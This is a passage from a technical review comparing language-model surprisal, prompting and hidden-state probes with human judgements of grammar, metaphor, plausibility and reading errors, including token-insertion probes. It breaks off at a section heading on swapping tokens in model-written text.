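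Models agree more closely with people on narrower tests of grammar. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tested 80 verbs in sentences such as "she told him the news", which English speakers can also phrase as "she told the news to him". Differences in surprisal from LLaMA-2 7B correlated with human acceptability judgements at 0.79, and every model with over a billion parameters exceeded 0.70. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) tested sentences that move a word out of one of two joined verb phrases, as in "What did she go to the shop and buy?" Speakers accept some of these more readily than others, and their judgements correlated with the models' scores at 0.54 to 0.80. Both experiments had the advantage of comparing closely matched sentences.

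### Novel metaphors

Judging whether a metaphor is new is similar to judging whether a sentence is familiar, except that the judgement concerns a single word. For example, people often talk about "attacking" an argument, but few have read of "arrested water". In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model assigns lower probability to words used in new metaphors.

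In their main test, Momen and colleagues compared surprisal from 16 versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with human novelty scores for 15,155 metaphorical words. The words came from a collection of fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Earlier researchers had produced the scores by showing annotators four of the words at a time and asking which was the most novel and which the most conventional. The best correlation, 0.42, came from the smallest GPT-2 model.

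They also tried two sets of artificial sentences that used the same words in both conventional and novel metaphors. One set came from an earlier experiment on how the brain handles metaphor, and GPT-4o wrote the other. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen novel metaphor has a higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one.

| Model | Real text, rated by people | Artificial sentences from the brain experiment |
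| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.819 | 0.638 |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.783 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.766 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.744 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.799 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.735 | 0.752 |

Larger models did worse on the real text and better on the artificial sentences. Momen and colleagues think word frequency explains this. Novel metaphors in real text tend to use rarer words, and small models assign rare words especially low probabilities, so they can score well without detecting anything about the metaphor. Word frequency can't help with the artificial sentences because each word appears in both novel and familiar metaphors. If this explanation is right, the smallest GPT-2 matches human judgements best on real text partly because of word frequency rather than the novelty of the metaphors.

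Even with an AUC of 0.82, most of the words that surprisal flags can be false positives when the target is rare. Only 353 of the 15,155 words counted as novel. If the surprisals of novel and conventional metaphors follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 74% of the novel ones also flags 26% of the conventional ones, and only about six in every hundred flagged words are novel. The same problem arises when surprisal is used to find a few odd sentences in a large body of normal text.

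Part of the problem is that surprisal depends only on what comes before a word, while the annotators read the whole sentence. The researchers therefore showed the model the sentence with a blank in place of the metaphor, followed by the complete sentence, and measured surprisal in the second copy. This raised the best correlation on real text to 0.50 but lowered the correlation for many combinations of model and dataset. People also find it hard to judge novelty consistently, so a perfect correlation was not possible.

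### Finishing a sentence

People can also complete a sentence instead of judging a finished one. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) used 3,085 sentences without their last word, each completed by at least 100 people. The share of people who gave a word serves as its human probability.

The models usually gave people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. The researchers then checked whether Pythia-160M, a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, still ranked the answers in the same order as people did. The most common human answer was the model's first choice only 28% of the time. Larger models in the same family did better, but the correlation between their rankings and people's stayed below 0.5 and improved little beyond 410 million parameters.

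People most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" or "wasp". Pythia-2.8B's top five predictions were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony". The "h" and "was" are probably the first tokens of "hive" and "wasp", since Jacobs and colleagues looked only at the first token of each word. They argue that this makes little difference because most human answers are single tokens, but it can make a model's answers look stranger than they are.

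On the same sentences, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found a rank correlation of at most 0.45 between model scores and human judgements, while the probabilities from Pythia and GPT-2 correlated with each other at 0.92. Agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either model's scores match human judgements.

The human data are also limited, because a hundred people giving one answer each can't show whether a word nobody gave is slightly unlikely or absurd. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that model probabilities are especially useful for these words. People asked for one word also tend to give the first that comes to mind, which is different from judging how likely a given word is.

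### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

All the model scores in these experiments so far came from probabilities. Asking a model directly can give a very different result. In the dispute over minimal pairs, GPT-3 did poorly when Dentella and colleagues asked it about grammar, but well when Hu, Mahowald and colleagues compared its probabilities.

Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, made the same comparison for plausibility, with human ratings as the standard. Each item paired a plausible sentence with a less plausible one, which could be unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny") or impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"). The researchers compared the two sentences' probabilities under three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral,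 Falcon and MPT. They also asked the models for judgements in several ways, such as choosing the more plausible sentence, answering yes or no, or giving a rating from 1 to 7.

The models gave the plausible sentence a higher probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. When the same models were questioned directly, their answers to many of the questions were no better than guessing. One version of Mistral did at least as well when asked to choose between two sentences as it did when scored by probability, but no single wording worked for every model. A poor answer to a question is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell two sentences apart.

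Probabilities also miss some distinctions that people make. All the models did much worse than people on the tutoring sentences. In one test from *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which compared impossible events with merely improbable ones, six models with up to 9 billion parameters picked the right sentence only 23% to 36% of the time, much worse than guessing. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) challenged the use of minimal pairs to test grammar. It included pairs of good sentences that differed only in how common the last two words were, to check how much frequency alone could change the surprisal.

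#### The effect of instruction tuning

Kauf and colleagues found little sign that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions, brings a model's probabilities closer to human judgement, even though people wrote or rated much of the training material. On the tutoring sentences, Mistral's accuracy fell from 82% to 73% after tuning. Across all nine comparisons of a model before and after tuning, accuracy fell in five, stayed the same in three and rose in one. Most of the changes were small, and only two of the falls were statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that tuning didn't help than that it did harm.

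Newer models show a similar pattern. In Momen and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning slightly improved Llama 3's agreement with people on real metaphors, but it usually reduced agreement elsewhere, and it lowered one of Qwen2.5's correlations by 0.14. The study of word order also found that instruction-tuned models often matched human judgements less closely than their base models did. The base model is usually the safer choice for comparing probabilities with human judgements.

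#### When asking works better

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, found a case where asking the model works better. Generics are general statements about a kind of thing, such as "Ducks lay eggs". People don't judge them simply by how many members of the kind they are true of. They accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", though more lions are male than have manes.

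An earlier experiment had collected human ratings of 84 generics. For those that describe a property, a formula with two ingredients predicted how far people accepted them:

acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01 × P × C

P, from 0 to 100, is how common people think the property is within the kind. C, from −3 to 3, is how strongly the property suggests that something belongs to the kind. Acceptability also runs from −3 to 3. If people give "Mosquitoes carry malaria" a P of 10 and a C of 2.5, the formula predicts a rating of 1.24, so they should accept the sentence even though few mosquitoes carry malaria. With a P of 50 and a C of −1, the predicted rating is −0.47.

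Abassy and colleagues put the same questions to twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The models combined the two ingredients broadly as people do, but less clearly. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are. Part of the remaining gap may be noise, because each model gave one whole-number rating while the human figures were averages over many people.

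The researchers then measured the probability that the six smaller models gave each property after the kind, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". These probabilities agreed with people less well than the models' answers did. Abassy and colleagues suggest that this is because the generics differ in every word, so their probabilities also reflect word length, word frequency and how often people write such statements. In Kauf and colleagues' pairs, the two sentences shared most of their words, which cancelled most of those effects. This suggests using probabilities when two sentences are closely matched, and at least trying a direct question when they are not.

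Answers depend on how the question is asked. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports two rounds of ratings by people and models. Agreement was generally higher in the second round, after the researchers changed the instructions to ask for a number and a short justification. GPT-4 agreed most closely with people. But the models matched people's ratings of sentences better than they matched the pattern of similarities between those sentences, so a model can rate sentences much as people do and still differ from them in how it relates those sentences to each other.

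Wang and colleagues built a classifier of grammatical sentences that uses neither a model's answers nor its probabilities. They trained it on English without human ratings, and it also outperformed probabilities in other languages. However, it needs access to a model's internal state, and developers of many newer models restrict even the probabilities. Asking the model directly may then be the only option.

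### What came before the sentence

All these methods treat a sentence in isolation, but both people and models judge it differently when it follows other text. One reason Golan and colleagues had people compare two sentences is that a rating of a single sentence depends partly on which others the person has just rated.

A suitable context can make a strange sentence sensible. Kauf and colleagues used 100 sets of sentences from an earlier experiment with people. In one set, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes little sense by itself or after "Anna was definitely a very cute child", but it makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". People's ratings rose with the helpful context, and so did the models' probabilities for the word "beak".

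The size of the effect depended heavily on where the researchers measured it. At the word "beak", the models gave a higher probability after the Halloween sentence than after the unhelpful one in 90% to 99% of sets. When the researchers used the whole sentence's probability, this fell to between 76% and 84% for the 7-billion-parameter models and to 64% for GPT-2. Once "beak" is in the context, a bright yellow tail is no longer very improbable, so the later words cancel part of the difference. A score for the whole sentence can therefore hide an oddity that is clear at a single token.

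Context can also mislead people and models in the same way. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied short Dutch stories in which the word "again" makes sense only if something has happened before. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent, but readers may not notice because it has already mentioned an apple. Psychologists call this a coherence illusion. Earlier experiments found that people read such passages faster than ones that didn't mention an apple earlier, and in one experiment people also rated them more acceptable.

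Takmaz and colleagues measured the surprisal of the last occurrence of "apple" in ten models whose training data included Dutch, among them Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their first experiment used 36 sets of four stories.

| What Megan did the day before | Does "again ate an apple" make sense? | Surprisal of "apple" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ate one apple, did not eat another | Yes | Lowest |
| Ate an apple, did not eat a pear | Yes | Second lowest |
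| Ate a pear, did not eat an apple | No | Second highest |
| Ate one pear, did not eat another | No | Highest |

All ten models showed this order. Mentioning an uneaten apple made the incoherent ending less surprising, as it does for people. For the two models that the researchers compared with eye-tracking data, surprisal also predicted how long readers looked at the words.

Part of the effect probably arises because language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared, relevant or not. But this doesn't explain all of it. The two middle rows each mention one apple, and surprisal was lower when Megan had eaten it, so the models' predictions also depended partly on what had happened. In a parallel experiment with "too" in place of "again", though, the Dutch-only models gave similar surprisals in these two cases.

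A test that uses human judgements as its only standard will miss mistakes that the model and people share. High agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a model is right about a text.

A long context can reverse a model's judgements. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, on minimal pairs. Before each pair they placed up to about 1,000 tokens of other sentences. Unrelated text from Wikipedia hardly changed the models' accuracy. Grammatical sentences that tested the same point of grammar raised it by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences that all broke the same rule lowered it sharply, by more than 70 points for the largest model, which then usually gave the ungrammatical sentence in the pair the higher probability.

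The bad examples harmed the larger models' judgements more. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models were picking up a pattern from the preceding text, and overlap in words or sentence structure couldn't explain the results. A false acceptance therefore need not come from anything the model learned in training, and the same model might give the same sentence a sensible score without the preceding text. The experiment tested only models, although earlier work has found that hearing ungrammatical sentences can lead people to produce more of them.

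### Why a disagreement doesn't reveal its cause

Golan and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not readily answer why these failed predictions arise". Their models differed in training text, design and training task. Even BERT and RoBERTa, which share a design, differed in how much text they had seen and in what they had to predict, so either difference could explain why RoBERTa matched people better.

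Patterns among the errors help only a little in finding their cause. The researchers found that GPT-2 was more inclined than people to favour artificial sentences whose words had little to do with one another, while ELECTRA was less inclined to. GPT-2 might have learned something misleading from its training text, or it might be missing something that people know, and the pattern doesn't show which.

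Similar judgements can also have different causes. Abassy and colleagues found that the models' ratings of generics depended most on whether the statement was factually true. The two human ingredients influenced the ratings mostly through that judgement of truth. To test this directly, the researchers altered the internal state of six models along a direction associated with truth. The models' acceptability ratings rose by 0.59 to 2.50 points on the seven-point scale per unit of change, whereas a random change of the same size moved them by at most 0.11. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal state themselves and measured the effect on the ratings.

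Golan and colleagues did something similar in a smaller experiment and found that the fault lay in the measure. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so there is no single obvious way to calculate the probability of a whole sentence. One popular method, pseudo-log-likelihood, hides each token in turn, has BERT predict it from all the others, and adds up the log probabilities. The researchers' own method starts with every word hidden and reveals them one by one, averaging over many random orders. They built sentences on which the two methods disagreed and showed them to 30 people.

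| Sentence | BERT, pseudo-log-likelihood | BERT, revealing words one by one | People choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I found so many in things and called. | −55.14 | −55.89 | 30 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.84 | −162.31 | 0 |

The popular method strongly favoured the second sentence because it contains long words that BERT splits into several tokens. When only one token of "schizophrenic" is hidden, BERT can easily predict it from the rest of the word, so each token gets a high probability even though the word makes no sense there. Both columns used the same BERT model, so the difference between them can't be due to anything the model had learned. On randomly chosen real sentences, the popular method had matched people slightly better than the researchers' own method, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

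## Inserting tokens into text the model reads

Golan and colleagues' algorithm could replace every word of a sentence, which makes it hard to tell which change a model responded to. In a token-insertion probe, a researcher adds or swaps just one token in a text and compares the model's scores for the two versions. Because only that token differs, any change in the scores must come from it. But the change may have little to do with whether the sentence is now wrong, since an extra token also makes the sentence longer and may be a rare word.

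### Choosing the sentence, token and position

It helps to start with a sentence that people accept and a specific guess about what the model has learned. One such sentence is "Two lawyers discussed the merger all afternoon." In standard English, people talk or argue about a merger, but they discuss it without "about". A model might have learned to expect "about" after any verb of speaking, and inserting "about" after "discussed" would test that.

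Inserting a token is easier to interpret than swapping one, because after a swap, a change in the score could come from the new token or from the loss of the old one. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) studies text embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Its tests add tokens at the beginning, at the end or at random positions. They omit replacement because replacing a token means deleting one and inserting another. An advantage of swapping is that it usually keeps the sentence the same length.

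Models such as GPT-2 read from left to right, so an inserted token can affect only the predictions that come after it, and a token inserted at the end of a sentence affects none. The model has no earlier words from which to predict a token inserted at the start, so Momen and colleagues put a special beginning-of-text token in front of each sentence.

Formatting can also spoil the test. Katz (2026) warns in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that a model divides its probability among different written forms of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". In many models the space before a word is part of the token, so "about" without its space is a different and much less likely token. The safest method is to type the new word into the sentence as a person would and then check how the model splits both versions into tokens.

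*Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) reports that word-by-word surprisal makes the wrong predictions about misspellings because it treats them all as unknown words. Readers should find "inocent" easier to read than "innocetn", and a model that predicts one character at a time can tell the two apart.

### Measuring the response

The probe gives three measurements: the surprisal of the inserted token, the surprisal of the tokens after it, and the log-probability of the whole sentence. In a left-to-right model, the tokens before the insertion keep the same surprisal, which leaves a simple relation between the three:

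fall in log-probability = surprisal of the inserted token + total change in surprisal of the later tokens

Here are invented figures for a model that has learned to expect "about" after "discussed".

| Token | Surprisal in the original | Surprisal with "about" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| lawyers | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| discussed | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| about | – | 1.2 |
| the | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| merger | 6.5 | 6.4 |
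| all | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| afternoon | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| . | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Log-probability** | −40.0 | −41.4 |
| **Mean log-probability** | −5.0 | −4.6 |

The total log-probability ranks the two versions correctly, with the original about four times as probable as the other. But the mean log-probability improves from −5.0 to −4.6, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model finds the sentence with the mistake more probable. The mean improves whenever the inserted token adds less surprisal than the original sentence's average per token, and here it adds only 1.4 nats against an average of 5.0. SLOR can fail in the same way, since it also averages over tokens. The problem is worst for short, common words such as "to" and "about", which are often easy to predict even where they don't belong.

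The total has the opposite fault. "Two lawyers quietly discussed the merger all afternoon" is a good sentence, but "quietly" might have a surprisal of 9 nats, so the total would fall much further than it did for "about".

The separate measurements are more informative than either score. In the table, the low surprisal of "about" and the small changes after it suggest that the model treats "discussed about the merger" as normal English. If someone inserts "to" into "She wanted the car", the surprisal of "to" will be low because it very often follows "wanted", and the error becomes clear only at "the". High surprisal at the inserted token with little change afterwards would fit an unexpected but harmless word like "quietly".

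How far to look beyond the insertion is partly a matter of judgement. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which swaps words in a model's own output, averages surprisal over the next eight tokens and leaves out the forced token because the model did not choose it. *Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the internal representation of one word helped BERT and two related models predict each of the other words in a sentence. The help generally faded with distance and was greater between words with a direct grammatical link. This suggests looking at the next few tokens and at any later word that depends on the inserted one, such as a verb that must agree with it. BERT reads in both directions, though, so the pattern may differ in models like GPT-2.

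### Controls and human ratings

A small response to "about" is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most useful control is to insert other words at the same position, chosen at random from single-token words roughly as common as "about". Suppose these words add 9 nats on average, compared with 1.4 for "about". All the altered sentences have nine tokens, so length can't explain the difference.

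The model might still predict "about" easily almost anywhere. The researcher can check by putting "about" in other positions and after other verbs, as in "Two lawyers cancelled about the merger". If it adds around 9 nats there too, the model's prediction of "about" depends on "discussed" or on verbs like it. A version with "talked about the merger" shows how the model responds where "about" is correct. The researcher then needs to repeat the whole test with many sentences, since any one of them may be unusual.

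People should rate the original, the altered version and the controls, with each person seeing only one version of a sentence so that they can't spot the change by comparing versions. If ratings fall sharply for "discussed about" but only slightly for "quietly discussed", while the model's surprisal rises sharply only for "quietly discussed", the model has made a false acceptance. It might still have learned correct statistics about speakers who were not among the raters, because "discuss about" is common in some varieties of English, including Indian English.

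### Training a classifier on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues also used random insertions, but to find out whether a model's hidden states carry information about grammar that its probabilities obscure. Hidden states are the lists of numbers a model computes at each token on the way to its prediction. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and books from Project Gutenberg, and damaged each sentence in one of three ways.

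| Damage | Original | Damaged version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert 1 to 5 random words | They had to do it. | They had to Krenz do it. |
| Delete 1 to 5 words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
| Shuffle five neighbouring tokens | It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come. | It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come. |

The researchers drew the inserted words from a list that held each distinct word once, so a rare name like "Krenz" was as likely to appear as "the". Most insertions were therefore obvious. Random damage sometimes leaves a good sentence, and some of the originals may have contained mistakes, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 original and 5,000 damaged sentences. It accepted about 94% of the originals and 6% of the damaged ones.

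They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, usually the closing punctuation mark, when the model has read the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that originals score high and damaged sentences score low, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A model computes its hidden states in successive layers, and the researchers trained a probe on each layer. They picked the best layer using damaged sentences held back from training, so no human judgement influenced the choice. The middle layers generally worked best.

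The six models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. All were base models, because instruction tuning changes a model's probabilities, which would have complicated the comparison. The researchers tested each probe on three collections of sentences labeled for acceptability. BLiMP consists of minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA contains single sentences, and SyntaxGym contains sets of related ones, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know" instead of "knows".

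| Test | Mean log-probability | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLiMP, choosing within pairs | 75–80% correct | 80–88% correct |
| BLiMP, sentences unpaired (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals of all six models. The probe did better in every comparison, although the two intervals overlap for OLMo-3-7B on SyntaxGym. It also did better than the models did when asked directly whether a sentence was grammatical, even after they had seen some examples.

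The probe's advantage over log-probability varied with the grammar being tested. Words like "ever" normally need a negative or something similar earlier in the sentence. On BLiMP's pairs that test such words, log-probability was right 67% to 72% of the time and the probe 80% to 91%. On pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, the probe did worse than log-probability in all six models, perhaps because it was trained on so many sentences with words missing by mistake.

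The researchers used mean log-probability for comparison because they had found that it worked better than total log-probability. They did not test a correction fitted to each model, such as MORCELA, which might have closed some of the gap. It could hardly have closed the gap within BLiMP's pairs, because the two sentences are usually so close in length and vocabulary that there is little to correct.

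#### Grammar and plausibility

The result reversed for plausibility. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" are both grammatical, but the first is more plausible. The probe was much worse than log-probability at picking the more plausible sentence in such pairs. This is a good sign for a measure of grammaticality, which should not depend on what is likely in the world.

The probe's scores were also only loosely related to the models' log-probabilities, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and at most 0.47 on any test. Giving the probe a sentence's log-probability as an extra input did not consistently help it. Yet a linear formula applied to the hidden state at the last token could account for 51% to 68% of the variation in mean log-probability across the test sentences. The hidden states therefore contain information about probability as well as the information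 the probe uses, and a linear probe can extract one without simply copying the other.

#### Other languages and a handful of neurons

The probes trained on English were also tested, unchanged, on six other languages in the Llama and Gemma models. At ranking single sentences, they matched or beat log-probability in every case. Their best result was in Swedish with Gemma-2-9B, where the AUC rose from 0.66 with log-probability to 0.83 with the probe. In Russian, log-probability did worse than guessing in all four models (0.44 to 0.47), while the probe reached 0.58 to 0.65. Dutch minimal pairs were an exception, since log-probability chose correctly more often than the probe in every model, for example 84% of the time against 77% in Llama-3.1-8B.

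Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly to one another, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60 in the smallest Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the models' training text. But they trained these probes on each language's test collection instead of on 50,000 damaged sentences, which could also explain the poor transfer.

The probe needs very little of the hidden state. The researchers trained it with a method that pushes most of its weights to zero, and it could still work well on BLiMP with 0.01% of the numbers (often called neurons) from all the layers, or about ten. Neurons picked at random also did better than guessing, though the advantage of the selected ones grew as fewer were used. So the information is spread widely through the model, but a few neurons carry a lot of it.

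#### Grammar or damage?

The probe was trained on damaged text, so it may detect only damage. The plausibility result doesn't rule this out, because "The actor won the battle" is undamaged and a damage detector wouldn't respond to it either. The result shows only that the probe measures something other than how likely a sentence is.

Its success on the human-made tests is better evidence. Inserting random words into a sentence or shuffling it wouldn't produce an error like "The cats licked itself", yet the probes did well on such pairs. They also detected when a word like "ever" lacked the negative it requires, which depends on a relation between words that may be some distance apart.

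Wang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes on BLiMP's subtle errors and applying them to the randomly damaged sentences. The AUC was 0.97 or 0.98 for every model. This fits the idea that the two kinds of error look alike in the hidden states, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because sentences like "They had to Krenz do it" are so badly broken that many different measures would catch them. In the harder direction, probes trained on random damage reached an AUC of at most 0.79 on BLiMP's unpaired sentences, so what they learned overlaps with grammaticality but falls well short of it.

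The probe also doesn't show that a model uses this information. Katz mentions an earlier warning that a classifier can find information in a hidden state that plays no part in what the model does. Testing whether the model uses it would require changing the hidden state and seeing how the model's predictions change, as Abassy and colleagues did for truth. An insertion probe's classifier is still a useful check on the model's probabilities. If a model gives "discussed about" a high probability but the classifier's score drops, the hidden states contain a sign of a problem that the probability doesn't show.

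### Errors that readers miss

People did not rate Wang and colleagues' damaged sentences, but almost anyone would notice "Krenz". Readers are much more likely to miss an extra "the".

In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2019) tracked the eye movements of 51 students as they read 108 sentences for comprehension. The students answered a question about the content after 72 of the sentences, and "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" after the other 36. Each of these 36 sentences had four versions, and each student saw only one version of each.

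| Version | Students who said something was wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet. | 3.1% |
| Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet. | 45.8% |
| Amanda jumped off swing and landed on her feet. | 67.5% |
| Amanda jumped off the swing swing and landed on her feet. | 90.2% |

Even when students looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 65.6% of the time, so the fact that the eyes often skip short words doesn't fully explain the misses. The rate may be lower in everyday reading, because these students knew they would be asked about errors.

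Readers miss some repeated words much more often than others of the same length. *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021) describes an experiment in which people reading aloud missed one copy of "the the" more than 30% of the time, but one copy of "one one" less than 5% of the time. Careful readers can also miss a repetition. Seventeen children aged seven and eight read slowly and often looked at both copies, but they reported an error in only 18% of sentences with a repeated "the", about as often as in sentences with no error.

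Readers also sometimes fail to notice when words are in the wrong order. In *You That Read Wrong Again!*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) asked French speakers, 57 in a laboratory and 94 online, to decide as quickly as possible whether five words formed a grammatical sentence. Some sequences were grammatical sentences with the third and fourth words swapped, as in "The white was cat big". Others had the same swap but were ungrammatical to begin with, as in "The white was cat slowly", so no single swap could repair them. According to Huang and Staub, participants wrongly accepted the first kind 12% to 16% of the time and the second kind about 3% of the time. Participants were also slower to reject the first kind.

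The second kind of sequence is a good control. Across the experiment, both kinds used the same words, and the two sequences in each pair became ungrammatical at the same point. They differed only in whether one swap would produce a correct sentence, so this must be what misled people.

#### Why readers miss them

Mirault and colleagues think that readers process several words at once and lose track of their order. Huang and Staub doubt this, partly because it doesn't explain why people overlook a missing "the", or why they miss a repeated "the" so much more often than a repeated noun. They prefer the idea that readers infer what the writer meant:

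P(intended sentence | words seen) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(words seen | intended sentence)

These are much the same factors as in Hu and colleagues' formula, but here the reader works back from the words to the message. A reader will overlook an error if the correct sentence is likely and the error is easy to make. The error can be the reader's own. Readers often recognise "the" while still looking at the word before it, and then look at it directly. Staub, Dodge and Cohen suggest that readers therefore mistake a second "the" for a single word they have processed twice, and that they are much less likely to do this with a longer, rarer noun.

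This account has difficulty explaining why readers' eye movements in these experiments showed no detectable disturbance when they failed to notice a repeated "the" or two swapped words. If readers first saw the error and then corrected it, they must have done so too quickly to slow their eyes detectably. Huang and Staub propose that readers sometimes hold two words briefly before fitting them into the sentence, which would let them settle on the right order without registering the wrong one.

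If a reader doesn't object to an inserted word, that is weak evidence that the sentence is acceptable. When a model gives the second "the" in "the the" a high surprisal and half the readers see nothing wrong, those readers have made the mistake. How weak the evidence is depends on the error. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (2023), which had readers underline mistakes as they found them, reports that people notice some kinds of naturally occurring error more than others.

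### Giving the same errors to models and readers

In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) compared readers with GPT-2 on sentences like "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication". The correct version differs only in having "editors" instead of "editor". GPT-2 gave "are" a probability of 0.046 in the correct version and 0.003 in the ungrammatical one, so the word's surprisal rose from about 3.1 to 5.8 nats. The 77 readers reported a problem in only 21.7% of the ungrammatical sentences, compared with 8.5% of the correct ones.

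A researcher who took these answers as the standard could record GPT-2's rejection as a mistake. But when the experimenters later gave 28 of the readers the sentence about the editor on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 rejected it, as GPT-2 had, and correctly explained why. An insertion probe should therefore collect answers both from people who have just read the sentence normally and from people who can study it for as long as they like. Where the two sets of answers differ, the first group's disagreement with the model may come from inattention.

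Readers' judgments of a sentence also depend on the other sentences in the test. A second experiment, with 69 readers, included some obvious errors, such as "the ships was used for commercial transport". Readers now rejected 35.5% of the sentences like the one about the editor. Anyone comparing human ratings from two insertion experiments would need to check that both had a similar share of bad sentences.

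In the eye-movement data, readers who noticed the error spent about 750 milliseconds longer on the whole sentence than those who accepted it. Readers who missed it spent only about 20 milliseconds longer on "are" and the next word than they did in the correct version, and the difference in GPT-2's surprisal fully accounted for that slowdown. Surprisal therefore captured the small effect of the verb's predictability on these readers, but a rise in surprisal did not mean that a reader would notice the error.

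An illusion can also affect people but not models. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many people until they try to say what it compares. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the probabilities from GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't show this illusion. For the 2025 paper, researchers asked people how they would correct such sentences, then combined the models' probabilities for the corrections with a measure of how much each correction changed the sentence. The result helped to explain how acceptable people found the sentences. A model's probabilities alone may therefore fail to predict a human judgement, but they can help to explain it when the calculation also accounts for the reader's guess at what the writer meant.

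Chatbots can make a similar kind of inference when asked what a damaged sentence means. Earlier work found that people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it were missing "to" before "the daughter", but are less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". Leaving out a word is an easier mistake to make than adding one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, on 20 sentences, some plausible and some implausible like these. ChatGPT gave the sensible but non-literal reading for 92% of the implausible sentences that lacked "to", and did so less often for those with an extra "to". Vicuna did not show this human-like difference.

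## Replacing tokens in text the model is writing

In most of the tests so far, the model read text from another source. An unexpected token can also appear in text the model is writing. At each step, a program picks one token from the model's prediction and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text. If a researcher replaces that token before the model runs again, the model has to continue from the replacement.

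In principle, this makes the swap easy to detect. When a model reads someone else's sentence, high surprisal may only mean that the writer had something unusual to say. When the model is writing, its predictions limit how surprising the next token should be. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, their surprisal equals the entropy on average. If it always picks the most probable token, the surprisal never exceeds the entropy. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia, with an entropy of 0.5 nats and a probability of 0.9 for "Canberra". If "canoe" appears instead, with a probability of one in a million and so a surprisal of 13.8 nats, it was almost certainly swapped in.

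The model's calculations for earlier tokens stay in memory, and later calculations can use them, so the information needed to detect the swap is available. But the model may not use it, and even if it does, its reply may not mention the swap.

### Swapping every "the"

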